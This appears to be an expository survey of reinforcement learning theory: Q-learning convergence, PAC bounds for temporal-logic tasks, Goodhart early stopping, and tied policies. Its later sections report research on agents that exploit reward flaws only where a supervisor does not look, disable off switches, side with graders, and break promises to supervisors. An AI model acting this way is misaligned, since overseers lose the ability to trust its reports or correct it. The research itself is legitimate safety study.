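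Linear Q-learning still has no general guarantee of convergence. *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes* (Kara, 2026) lists three special cases in which it converges. In the first, the costs and transition probabilities are exactly linear in the program's inputs. The second requires a coverage condition like that of Melo and colleagues. In the third, the situations are divided into cells, with one table entry for each cell and action.

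Cells make Q-learning converge, but not necessarily to a good policy. Suppose the courier's two junctions fall into one cell, and the robot explores by turning right with probability p at each. Half of the updates for each action come from the first junction, where the target is the cell's own best entry M. The other half come from the second, where a right turn succeeds with probability p and a left turn with probability 0.6(1 − p). The entries converge to

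Q(right) = M/2 + p/2 and Q(left) = M/2 + 0.6(1 − p)/2

The learned policy turns right only if p is above 0.375, the same threshold as for gradient ascent. With p = 0.3, the entries are 0.36 and 0.42, and the robot goes left twice no matter how long it trains.

Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier described a related problem in 2018, which they called delusional bias. Q-learning updates each value as if the robot will take the best action at every later step, even if no policy that the network can represent would take all those actions. Suppose that turning right and then left always leads to the office, turning right twice works half of the time, and turning left first works 60% of the time whatever comes next. Suppose also that the network can assign different values to the two junctions, but always rates the same direction higher at both. When Q-learning updates the value of turning right at the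 first junction, it uses the value of turning left at the second. If the first junction has enough weight in training, the network can end up rating right higher at both. The robot then succeeds only half of the time, although always turning left would succeed 60% of the time.

To fix this, Lu and colleagues store each value with the choices it depends on, and combine values only when a single policy can make all of those choices. This adds bookkeeping that ordinary Q-learning doesn't need.

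### An equation with too many solutions

Q-learning can get stuck on wrong values in a loop without discounting, as Bozkurt and colleagues pointed out. This happens because the Bellman equation, which sets each state's value equal to the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, can then have more than one solution. With ordinary discounting, only the correct values satisfy the equation. Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* that the solution may not be unique when discounting applies only in accepting states, as in eventual discounting.

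Their example has three states. From the start, action α leads to an accepting state where the robot stays forever, and β leads to a non-accepting state where it also stays forever. If γ_B is the discount factor in accepting states, the equations for the two final states are

V(accepting) = 1 − γ_B + γ_B · V(accepting) and V(non-accepting) = V(non-accepting)

The first equation has one solution, 1. Every number solves the second equation, although the true value is 0. If the solution found is 2, the program chooses β, and the robot never satisfies the specification.

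Xuan and colleagues prove that the solution is unique if all states are discounted. When non-accepting states are not discounted, the solution is unique if the program also sets the value to 0 in every group of states that contains no accepting state and that the robot can never leave. The designer may not know which groups these are, since that depends on which transitions are possible.

With a table, starting all entries at 0 solves the problem in this example, because nothing ever raises the entry for the non-accepting room. But if a network estimates the values and the room looks like the station, training can raise the room's value along with the station's, for instance to 0.7. Updates in the room then leave its value at 0.7. If α reached the station only 60% of the time, the program would now choose β.

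A discount factor just below 1 makes the solution unique again, but learning then corrects mistakes very slowly. At γ = 0.99999 and a step size of 0.1, each update in the room lowers the room's value by one part in a million, so halving the error takes about 690,000 updates.

### How well deep networks do on new specifications

The theorems don't cover deep networks, so the evidence on how well these networks work comes from tests. Guo and colleagues' benchmark compares five methods that train one policy for many LTL specifications. In the tasks, a robot moves on a grid of letters, moves among coloured zones, or reaches for coloured regions with an arm. Each entry in the table gives the average success rate on specifications like those used in training, followed by the rate on specifications unlike them. All of these tasks have a definite end.

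| Method | Letters | Zones | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 59% → 1% | 58% → 4% | 37% → 0% |
| GCRL-LTL | 76% → 66% | 85% → 63% | 90% → 82% |
| RAD-Embeddings | 91% → 79% | 92% → 69% | 96% → 75% |
| DeepLTL | 83% → 70% | 84% → 71% | 98% → 95% |
| GenZ-LTL | 98% → 94% | 98% → 96% | 100% → 100% |

The results on familiar specifications show that training can end far from the optimum. The best policy for the zones must succeed at least as often as GenZ-LTL, so LTL2Action's 58% success rate is at least 40 percentage points below the best policy's. The benchmark doesn't separate possible causes such as local optima, poor value estimates or too little training.

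The drop on unseen specifications has a clearer explanation. LTL2Action feeds the remaining formula into a network, and an unfamiliar formula can be unlike any input in training. DeepLTL uses sequences of subgoals, which can be longer than those in training. GenZ-LTL gives the network only the current subgoal and what to avoid on the way there, so a new specification mostly breaks down into familiar pieces. Considering only the current subgoal can, in principle, lead to the same short-sighted choices as HRM's separate options, but in these tests GenZ-LTL still needed the fewest steps on unseen specifications in all three environments.

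Tasks that go on forever are harder. When Guo and colleagues tested robots on patrolling among the zones while avoiding some colours, 46% of GCRL-LTL's runs entered a forbidden zone, compared with 34% for DeepLTL and 4% for GenZ-LTL. If GenZ-LTL's risk stayed at 4% for each further stretch of the same length, only about 13% of robots would complete 50 stretches without entering a forbidden zone.

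## Finite training and early stopping

Tabular Q-learning with ordinary discounting avoids the problems described in the previous section, because its values converge to those of an optimal policy. But the convergence theorem assumes that training never ends, while every real run stops. The kind of guarantee determines what a user can conclude about the policy when training stops. For most temporal-logic tasks, the most useful kind doesn't exist without extra knowledge of the environment.

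### What holds when training stops

Convergence in the limit does not guarantee anything about the policy at any particular step. Alur and colleagues point out that convergence can be arbitrarily slow, and that its speed depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

Under a PAC guarantee, the user chooses an error ε and a failure probability δ. A formula then gives a sample size N that depends on ε, δ, the task and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities. After N samples, the policy is within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ, so the user knows in advance when to stop.

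Alur and colleagues use a variant that limits the number of bad policies. With high probability, at most N policies in an endless run fall short by more than ε. The bad ones may come late, so even if N is 10,000, the millionth policy may be bad. But as long as the limit holds, a user who picks one of the first million policies at random will get a bad one at most 1% of the time.

Regret adds up the shortfalls. If v* is the best satisfaction probability and v_k is that of the policy used in episode k, the regret after K episodes is

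R(K) = (v* − v₁) + (v* − v₂) + … + (v* − v_K)

An algorithm is "regret-free" if its average regret R(K)/K goes to 0. Such an algorithm can still keep using bad policies forever. Suppose the courier uses a policy that never arrives in every episode whose number is a perfect square (1, 4, 9, 16, ...), and a perfect policy in all others. After 10,000 episodes it has used the bad policy 100 times, so its average regret is only 0.01. But episode 10,000 is one of those 100, so a user who stops there is left with the bad policy. Picking a random episode's policy helps here too, because its expected shortfall equals the average regret.

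### Two buttons

Yang and colleagues proved that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable exactly when some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether a run satisfies it. "Stay safe for 100 steps" meets this condition, but "always stay safe", "eventually reach the office" and "always eventually return to the station" do not.

The proof compares two environments. Suppose the courier robot is in a hall with a red button and a green one. In building 1, each press of the red button opens the way to the office with probability p, and each press of the green one drops the robot into a cellar with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens, and the robot can press again. In building 2, the buttons' effects are swapped. The task is "eventually office". In either building, a robot that always presses the correct button succeeds with probability 1, however small p is.

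The press that finally has an effect leads to the office in one building and to the cellar in the other. Any policy's satisfaction probabilities in the two buildings therefore sum to 1, and no policy is within ε of the best in both if ε is below ½.

Now suppose the robot has collected N samples and no press has had an effect. Such a record is equally likely in both buildings, so the algorithm can't tell them apart. In at least one of them, it then outputs an acceptable policy with probability at most ½. The chance of a record like this is at least (1 − p)ᴺ, so in that building the algorithm fails with probability at least ½(1 − p)ᴺ. For this to be no more than δ, we need

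N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p)

With δ = 0.1, the algorithm needs at least 16 samples for p = 0.1, about 1,609 for p = 0.001 and 1.6 million for p = 0.000001. Since p can be any positive number, no fixed N is enough for every building. The bound holds even if the algorithm can start each sample in any state.

Discounted rewards avoid this problem because rare events hardly affect them. If the robot earns 1 on arrival, γ = 0.99 and p = 0.000001, the correct button has an expected return of about 0.0001 and the wrong one 0. Both returns are within 0.01 of the optimum, so a PAC algorithm for discounted rewards can meet its guarantee and still return a policy that always ends in the cellar. Yang and colleagues conjecture that several of the temporal-logic rewards from earlier sections are PAC-learnable for any fixed choice of their parameters. If they are right, those guarantees would also apply to the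 reward and not to the satisfaction probability.

Alur and colleagues independently proved that no PAC algorithm exists for safety tasks as a class. Yang and colleagues' result is stronger because it covers each formula separately. For every formula that no fixed number of steps can decide, there is either a run that satisfies it but could at any time still turn into a violation, or a run that violates it but could at any time still turn into a success. We can therefore label the two buildings so that satisfying the formula depends on whether the robot reaches the office. For "always eventually station", we can label the hall and the office as stations, but not the cellar. The robot leaves the hall at some point with probability 1, and it then satisfies the formula only if it is in the office.

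### Fifteen algorithms on the same problem

Yang and colleagues also tested existing methods, combining five temporal-logic rewards with three learning algorithms. The rewards included those of Sadigh and colleagues, Hahn and colleagues, and Bozkurt and colleagues. One of the two test problems was the two-button environment. They tried five values of p between 0.1 and 0.001, and 21 values of N between 10 and 100,000. For each combination they repeated the training many times and measured how often the learned policy was within 0.1 of the best.

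For each p, this success rate rose from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve as N grew, and smaller values of p required a larger N to reach the same rate. Yang and colleagues report that the number of samples needed for a 90% success rate grew exponentially as p fell. But they lowered p by a constant factor each time, so growth proportional to 1/p, as in the lower bound, would also look exponential from one step to the next. The other problem, a grid on which the robot sometimes fails to move, gave similar results.

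Yang and colleagues chose settings that let all fifteen algorithms converge within 100,000 steps, so the experiments don't show that they are bad. But a user who doesn't know p can't tell which curve applies, and so can't tell whether 10,000 samples are plenty or far too few.

### Changing the task or knowing more

One way around this problem is to set a deadline. Yang and colleagues prove that formulas with a fixed horizon H are PAC-learnable. Their upper bound on the number of samples contains terms in H³ and H⁴, so extending the deadline tenfold can raise the bound by a factor of up to 10,000. A deadline also changes what counts as a good policy. If the courier has to reach the office within 1,000 steps and p is 0.000001, even the right button succeeds only 0.1% of the time, so choosing the wrong one lowers the chance of success by at most 0.1 percentage points.

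Another way is to use knowledge about the environment. If the user knows that no possible transition has a probability below 0.001, about 2,300 presses are enough for a 90% chance of seeing an effect. Palasamudram and colleagues list other quantities that make PAC guarantees possible, such as the mixing time, which is roughly how long the process takes to settle into its long-run behaviour. With p = 0.000001, the two-button process takes about a million steps to settle, so a user who knows that it settles within 10,000 can rule out that value of p. Someone who wrote a simulator may know such numbers, but they are hard to find for a real building because they depend on rare events, which people have seldom observed.

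*Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani, 2024) uses a known minimum transition probability to bound the regret. Before each episode, the program works out which transition probabilities are plausible given the data. It then follows the policy that would be best under the most favourable of them, so the robot tries actions it has little data on. An episode ends at the goal or at a deadline, and after a failure the robot starts again from the beginning. The proof counts every episode that misses its deadline as a complete loss, but shows that few do. For a general LTL formula, the program first learns which transitions are possible, then computes the regions where the robot can satisfy the formula forever and uses these as the goal.

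Apart from logarithmic factors, the regret grows no faster than √K, so the average regret shrinks at least as fast as 1/√K. The bound is explicit, so a user can calculate when the average is small enough to stop. For the original courier, with five states and two actions, the bound on the average regret falls below 0.1 after about 1.7 billion episodes, at 90% confidence and with deadlines of at most 20 steps. With the longest deadlines that the theory allows, this takes more than 10¹⁶ episodes. These are worst-case figures. In a gridworld test, the algorithm converged in fewer episodes than a PAC algorithm for LTL. Even when the bound is small, it applies to the average regret of all the policies so far, not to the regret of the last one.

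An algorithm can also return a bound on how far its policy falls short of optimal. Yang and colleagues cite a 2019 method by Ashok and colleagues that does this after running for a fixed time on tasks such as "eventually office". If no button has had an effect by then, the bound may be 1, which gives no information about the policy but makes clear that there is no guarantee.

### Optimal from some unknown point on

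Without extra knowledge, a learning algorithm can at best converge in the limit, and Alur and colleagues left open whether even this was possible for LTL. Le and colleagues proved that it is. They translate the formula into an average reward and then solve a series of discounted problems. In round k, they run a PAC algorithm with discount factor 1 − 1/k, error 1/k and failure probability 1/k².

If a policy's average reward per step is g below the best, its return with a discount factor of 1 − 1/k falls short by about gk for large k, because the return adds up roughly k steps' worth of reward. This shortfall grows with k while the permitted error 1/k shrinks. If policies choose one fixed action in each state, there are finitely many of them, so g has a smallest positive value. Every successful round after some point therefore returns a policy with the highest average reward. The expected number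 of failed rounds is at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, or about 1.64, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail.

Le and colleagues' theorem for average rewards gives a finite round after which every policy is optimal, although Palasamudram and colleagues summarise Le and colleagues' result as convergence in value and describe the guarantee for their own staged algorithm as stronger. A clearer difference is that the staged algorithm's decisive stage depends on properties of the environment, such as the gap between the best and second-best policies.

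A user who knew the gap would know when to stop. Palasamudram and colleagues prove a lower bound on it for transition probabilities that are fractions. If D is the largest common denominator for any state and action, two policies that choose one fixed action in each state have either the same values or values that differ by at least

(2D)^(−2|A||S|) · 2^(−2|S|)

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. For the courier, D is 10 and the bound is about 10⁻²⁹, although the true gap is 0.1. Since the permitted error halves at each stage, a user who relied on this bound would wait until stage 97 instead of stage 4. Stage 97 alone requires about 8 × 10²⁹ rounds of updates to the value estimates, which no computer could finish.

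The algorithm also computes lower and upper bounds on the best satisfaction probability, and a user might wait for them to meet before stopping. Palasamudram and colleagues tested a practical version on nine standard benchmarks and found that the policy's success rate usually settled by stage 2. In one benchmark, a model of philosophers who share forks, the policy was optimal from stage 2, but the bounds only began to close around stage 16, when the permitted error is 16,384 times smaller than at stage 2. The researchers could tell that the policy was optimal this early because they knew the right answer.

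The bounds can also meet at the wrong value. Suppose p is 0.000001 in the two-button hall. At stage 10, the algorithm assumes that no possible transition has a probability below 1/1,024. If it accepts the same probability of error here, it treats the hall as having no exit after about 7,100 presses of each button have no effect. The chance of this happening is over 98%. Both bounds are then 0, although the best policy reaches the office with certainty. The assumed minimum doesn't fall below the true probability until stage 20.

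A better stopping rule can't solve this in general. Suppose a rule eventually stops in every building, including a third one where neither button ever does anything. In the third building, it will stop within some number of steps M with probability 99%. If p is small enough, the robot will almost certainly see no effect within M steps in buildings 1 and 2 either. The rule will then almost always stop before the robot has learned anything, and the policy will be wrong about half the time in at least one of those two buildings. A user can avoid this by waiting until a button has an effect, but would then wait forever in the third building.

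### Stopping on purpose

Despite its risks, stopping early can help when the reward is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains how this happens during training and derives a rule for stopping before it does.

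Suppose a robot can spend each minute packing parcels fast, packing them carefully or doing nothing. It packs 1 parcel a minute when it works fast and 0.8 when it is careful, but half of the parcels it packs fast break. The proxy counts all packed parcels, while the designer wants intact ones.

| Activity | Packed per minute | Intact per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 | 0.5 |
| Careful | 0.8 | 0.8 |
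| Idle | 0 | 0 |

The robot starts by spending a third of its time on each activity. It packs 0.60 parcels a minute, of which 0.43 are intact. If training changes these shares in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, idle time shrinks and both kinds of packing increase. When idle time reaches zero, the robot packs fast 56% of the time and carefully 44%, and produces 0.63 intact parcels a minute. From then on, it can raise the proxy only by replacing careful packing with fast packing. At the proxy's optimum, it always packs fast, and only 0.50 parcels a minute are intact.

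Karwowski and colleagues show that the same geometry applies to every finite MDP. For each state and action, the occupancy measure η(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. The expected return is the sum of η(s, a)R(s, a) over all states and actions, so it is linear in η. The possible occupancy measures form a shape with flat faces, and each corner corresponds to a policy that always takes the same action in a given state. In the packing example, this shape is a triangle.

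Steepest ascent on the proxy first moves straight in the direction of the proxy reward. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90°, the true return rises too. When the path reaches a face, it turns and continues along that face, and the true return may start to fall. Karwowski and colleagues prove that each new stretch gains less proxy return per unit of distance than the one before, so the risk of a fall grows as training continues.

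The designer doesn't know the true reward, but may know that its angle to the proxy is at most θ. If training moves at an angle a to the proxy, it could be moving at an angle of up to a + θ to the true reward. The true return can fall only if this is more than 90°, which is the same as cos a < sin θ. The rule is therefore to stop before the first step from πᵢ to πᵢ₊₁ for which

(J(πᵢ₊₁) − J(πᵢ)) / ‖ηᵢ₊₁ − ηᵢ‖ < sin θ · ‖MR‖

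Here J is the proxy return. MR is the part of the proxy reward R along directions in which the occupancy measure can change, and ‖MR‖ is its length. The left side is the gain per unit of distance, which equals ‖MR‖ until the path first hits a face. For θ = 30°, training stops once this rate drops below half its initial value.

In the packing example, the angle is about 33°, so the threshold is 54% of the initial gain. The gain is only 19% along the edge without idle time, so the rule stops the robot at 0.63 intact parcels a minute. It would stop at the same point if no parcels broke, and the designer would then lose 9% of the possible output.

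The rule guarantees that no step before the stop lowers the return for any reward within θ of the proxy. If the gain per unit of distance keeps falling, as it does under steepest ascent, the policy at the stop also has the best worst-case return of any policy along the path. If the gain doesn't keep falling, the rule can stop at a worse point, but it still protects against a fall in return. Setting θ too small removes that protection, and Karwowski and colleagues warn that the result can then be as bad as if training had never stopped early.

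Karwowski and colleagues tested the early stopping rule on grids, trees and random environments with up to 512 states, where they had constructed both the true reward and the proxy. Without early stopping, the true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of about 30,000 experiments. With the rule, this never happened, but the agent lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The 19.3% figure depends on how they generated the proxies, by mixing the true reward with a random one, so it doesn't predict how often proxies written by designers will fail.

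They also give a formula for the worst-case return that a designer can maximise directly over all policies. As a function of the occupancy measure, the formula has no local maxima below the global maximum. But a network's weights affect the occupancy measure in complicated ways, so training can still get stuck before it reaches the maximum.

The geometric argument applies only when the true objective is linear in the occupancy measure η, and satisfaction probability often isn't. For the patrol robot, a tiny risk at every visit barely changes η but greatly lowers the satisfaction probability, so the stopping rule can't prevent this loss. Measuring η also takes a lot of computation in large environments, where programs have to estimate it from sampled runs.

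In a comment on a blog post also titled *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, John Wentworth objected that Goodhart's law is about generalisation, not approximation. If a proxy is within ε of the true value everywhere, optimising it gives a true value within 2ε of the best possible. The well-known failures happen when the proxy stops tracking the goal at all in new circumstances, as when a bounty on dead snakes led people to breed snakes. One of the researchers replied that their angle θ gives equal weight to all states and actions, including those that current policies rarely reach. By this measure the snake bounty was a poor proxy from the start, even if it looked accurate while people were catching wild snakes. A designer who estimates θ from familiar behaviour could therefore greatly underestimate it.

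## When several policies earn the same reward

Suppose training avoids all these problems and returns a policy that earns the maximum reward. The designer still can't be sure what the policy will do in a situation that never came up in training, because many policies may earn that maximum.

The courier robot now starts in a corridor with a door at each end. In training, the east door is red, the west door is blue, and the office is always behind the east door. The robot earns a reward of 1 if it goes to the office, so the policies "go to the red door" and "go east" both earn the maximum. In the next building, the office is behind a red door at the west end, so "go to the red door" always succeeds there and "go east" always fails.

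The number of tied policies grows quickly with the number of situations that never arise in training. If there are 20 such situations and four actions in each, then 4²⁰ policies, or about a trillion, differ only in what they do there and earn the same expected reward.

With a table, training never changes the initial entries for those situations, because Q-learning and softmax gradient ascent update only the entries for states the robot visits. If all entries start at 0, the choice depends on how the program breaks ties, for instance by taking the first action in a list.

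With shared parameters, training does affect behaviour in the new building. Suppose the policy gives each door a score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and converts the scores into softmax probabilities. The input x₁ is 1 for a red door and 0 for a blue one, x₂ is 2 for an east door and 0 for a west one, and both weights start at 0. Each gradient step raises a weight in proportion to its input, so w₂ is always twice w₁. In the new building, the blue east door scores 2w₂ = 4w₁ and the red west door scores w₁, so the robot prefers the east door and misses the office. If the designer had coded red as 3 instead of 1 and kept the same reward, the red door would have the higher score.

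### Ties within training

Ties also occur in situations the policy regularly encounters. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* considers two ways of completing a task that earn the same reward but differ in something the reward doesn't measure. Training can then exaggerate whichever behaviour the model started with.

Suppose a model solves a coding task in style A 20% of the time and in style B 10% of the time, and otherwise fails. Both styles earn 1 and failure earns 0. Ordinary gradient ascent on softmax scores raises each style's score in proportion to its probability, so A's score rises faster. With small steps, by the time the failure rate has fallen to 1%, the model uses A 92% of the time and B less than 7%. Natural policy gradient raises each score according to its advantage alone. Both styles have the same advantage, so A stays exactly twice as likely as B, and at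 the same failure rate the model uses them 66% and 33% of the time. Both models earn 0.99 on average, and they differ only because of the algorithm.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies the same rule to a language model trained with GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares several answers to one prompt. If a behaviour appears in a fraction π of the answers and has a mean advantage of Ā, each batch raises its log-weight by

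Δθ = κη · π · Ā

where κη is a constant of the training recipe. How common a behaviour was before reinforcement learning helped to predict how common it would be afterwards, but combining this with its advantage gave more accurate predictions.

A behaviour that earns no reward can also spread because it tends to accompany one that does. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes an experiment with a small tabular policy in which the reward depended only on each action's hidden quality. Some actions also had a trait that did not affect the reward. The trait became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when the correlation was negative. The Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the change in a trait's average to its covariance with success, closely matched the results. A trait that no action displayed could not spread, however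 strong its correlation with reward.

Chance also affects which policy training finds. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained the small language model Qwen3.5-2B 60 times from the same starting point, with the same prompts in the same order. The model graded its own answers from 0 to 9. Some of the resulting models claimed to have human-like feelings, some wrote hyphenated word salad, and one awarded itself "a full Band 10/10" in its answers. These policies are not strictly tied, because each model's grading could change as it learned, so the runs did not share a fixed reward. But the starting model's grades did little to distinguish between answers. When it replied with just a number, it gave the top grade, 9, in 42 of 71 cases.

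### Algorithms that differ when a supervisor steps in

Langlois and Everitt, in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study what happens when a supervisor can replace the action a policy chose. In an ordinary MDP, an algorithm can reach an optimal policy either by searching for the policy with the highest total reward or by solving the Bellman equation for optimal values. With a supervisor, these two methods can lead to different policies.

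Q-learning updates each entry using the best entry in the next state, whether or not the supervisor would allow the action it corresponds to. Sarsa, a related method, instead uses the entry for a particular next action. Langlois and Everitt test a "virtual" version, which samples this action from the policy, and an "empirical" version, which uses the action the agent actually carried out. They also test an evolution strategy, which tries whole policies and favours those with higher total reward.

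In the main test, an agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and ends up in the other one 10% of the time. It can then complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Honest work earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor makes the agent abort, which earns −3.

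| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Works honestly | Exploits | 2.7 |

Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its runs. The expected rewards follow from the rules of the test, under which a policy that chooses reality and always works honestly would earn 1.8.

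Q-learning converged to the policy that would be optimal if there were no supervisor. Langlois and Everitt prove that this happens in general if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. So a convergence theorem can hold while the learned policy earns far less than the maximum reward in its training environment. The evolution strategy found a policy that earns the maximum reward but behaves well only where the supervisor checks. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning's policy may be preferable despite its low reward, because it reveals the flaw to the supervisor.

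No algorithm was safer in every test. When the agent could disable its off switch, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while the other two disabled it. When the agent could drink whisky that made its later actions mostly random, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank it and the other two didn't. Both results occurred because an algorithm that ignores interference from a supervisor also ignores interference from whisky.

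### Whether trained agents pursue reward

In 2022, Langosco and colleagues published a well-known example of a trained agent with the wrong goal. They rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a game level. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the agent learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal that only coincided with the intended one in training. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) has since covered over 100 ways of training agents on one or more tasks in sequence, with tests in over 250 unfamiliar environments. It identifies salient features as a driver of the results, which fits the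 example of the courier with the red door.

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* concludes from such ties that a high reward in training is not enough to show that an agent pursues reward. Suppose an agent receives a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object. Selecting agents for high reward then selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward.

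Turner expects most trained agents not to be like this, because a reward strengthens the computations that led to it. A robot that learns to put rubbish in a bin is probably responding to rubbish and bins, so the reward strengthens those responses. If the robot later discovers a button that delivers the reward directly, its training will not have given it a tendency to press buttons for reward. In 2023, Turner added that the essay is about policy-gradient methods that learn without a model of the environment, such as PPO.

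Convergence theorems seem to contradict this view. Under their conditions, Q-learning finds the best action in every state, so the robot will eventually press the button if it gives more reward than the bin. Turner replies that these conditions don't hold in the real world, where an agent that tried every action at least once would quickly destroy itself.

Which side is right depends on how the robot explores. Suppose it earns 1 for using the bin and 10 for pressing the button. If it uses Q-learning and presses the button at random in 1% of episodes, it has a 95% chance of pressing the button at least once in 300 episodes. If the button's Q-table entry starts at 0 and the step size is 0.5, one press raises the entry to 5, and from then on the robot prefers the button. So the theorem gives the right prediction in a small simulator with forced exploration.

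Now suppose the robot has a softmax policy that nearly always uses the bin and presses the button with probability one in a million. With exact gradients and a step size of 1, the button becomes the more likely choice after about 56,000 steps. But an exact gradient depends on rewards the robot has never received. If the robot learns only from its own episodes, its first press takes a million episodes on average, and until then it gets no information about the button's reward. After that press, a single update can raise the probability of pressing again to 98%. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach of agents that might press it while exploring, until they can predict what pressing it would do to them.

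A language model can't try every possible answer, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ answers of 100 tokens each. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points out that exploration determines which parts of the policy space the reward function ever evaluates. Outside those parts, we can't use the convergence theorems to predict what the model will do.

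Turner's argument doesn't settle the matter either. If training selects equally for reward and for everything that accompanies it, that isn't evidence against reward-seeking. The prediction that agents won't seek reward depends on which computations they start with. A robot that starts from random weights may have no concept of reward, but a language model has been trained on text about graders and tests before reinforcement learning begins. Turner acknowledges that he had not yet analysed how pretraining changes the starting point, and that training on many different tasks might strengthen reward-focused thinking, because such thinking can help with all of them.

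### Models that side with the grader

A model that does what its developer intends and one that does what its grader rewards behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark and colleagues distinguished the two by changing what models believe about their graders. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on about 9,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos, describing a grader that prefers one coding style and users who prefer the opposite. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The difference in behaviour between the copies shows whose preference the model follows. In other pairs, the preference opposing the grader's came from the developer's leadership or a fictional EU law instead of the users.

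The documents need to describe both preferences. When the documents in early experiments described only one authority's preference, models inferred that other authorities shared it. A model could then adopt the grader's style to please its users.

The researchers applied the method to checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the models' preferences shifted toward the grader as training went on. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, the models' preferences changed much less.

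In one test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could not finish its task without it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, depending on what the documents said about the grader.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

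The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before the researchers trained it on any documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. Training on documents about a grader that rewards honesty made it keep its promises. A developer who saw only the 9% figure could easily mistake this behavior for a commitment to honesty.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. They also tested a version that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on tests. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking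 by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the researchers' shorter account, adds that a version of Kimi K2.5 with similar training shifted far less, which fits Redwood's impression that it had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

On these tasks, the late o3 checkpoint comes close to Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, since it often does what it believes the grader rewards instead of what it believes its developer wants. But the experiment can't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations close to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible and carry different risks.

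The finding may not extend to other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the coding environments they tested. The method may also stop working as models improve. One of the researchers commented on the forum version of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that fake documents might not convince more capable models, which could notice that they are false.

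Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements can be used to test arguments like that of Højmark and colleagues, who expect reward-seeking to grow with further training because tracking the grader's preferences scores well in many environments. Their reasoning agrees with Turner's remark about training on many tasks. But the framework describes how traits spread during training, so forecasting behaviour outside training requires a further assumption about how those traits generalise.

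### Theorems about power-seeking

The gap between optimal and trained policies also makes theorems with alarming conclusions weaker evidence about trained policies. Turner and colleagues' theorem about power-seeking, from the first section, compares how many reward functions favour each option. Suppose an agent can shut down or continue to one of nine other final outcomes, and we draw a reward for each of the ten outcomes independently from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the optimal policy shuts down for only 10% of reward functions.

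This calculation does not involve training. Suppose an agent uses a Q-table whose entries all start at 0, and it never faced this choice in training. Its entries for this choice are still 0, so it takes the first action in its list. If that action is "shut down", the agent shuts down under every reward function.

Turner came to doubt this kind of inference. *Reward is not the optimization target* says that any reasoning based on the premise that agents optimise reward is "suspect until otherwise supported". That includes using Turner's own theorem to predict how trained agents will behave. But the essay makes a similar argument when it claims that an intelligent agent with almost any learned goal would avoid the reward button, because pressing it would change the agent's values and so make it less likely to achieve that goal. This argument assumes that trained agents have stable goals and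 plan competently for them, which also needs evidence.

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar tried to extend the power-seeking result to trained agents. They assume that the agent's goal is chosen uniformly at random from those that fit its behaviour in training. If training never involved any of the ten outcomes, it does not constrain their rewards, and the probability of shutdown is again 10%.

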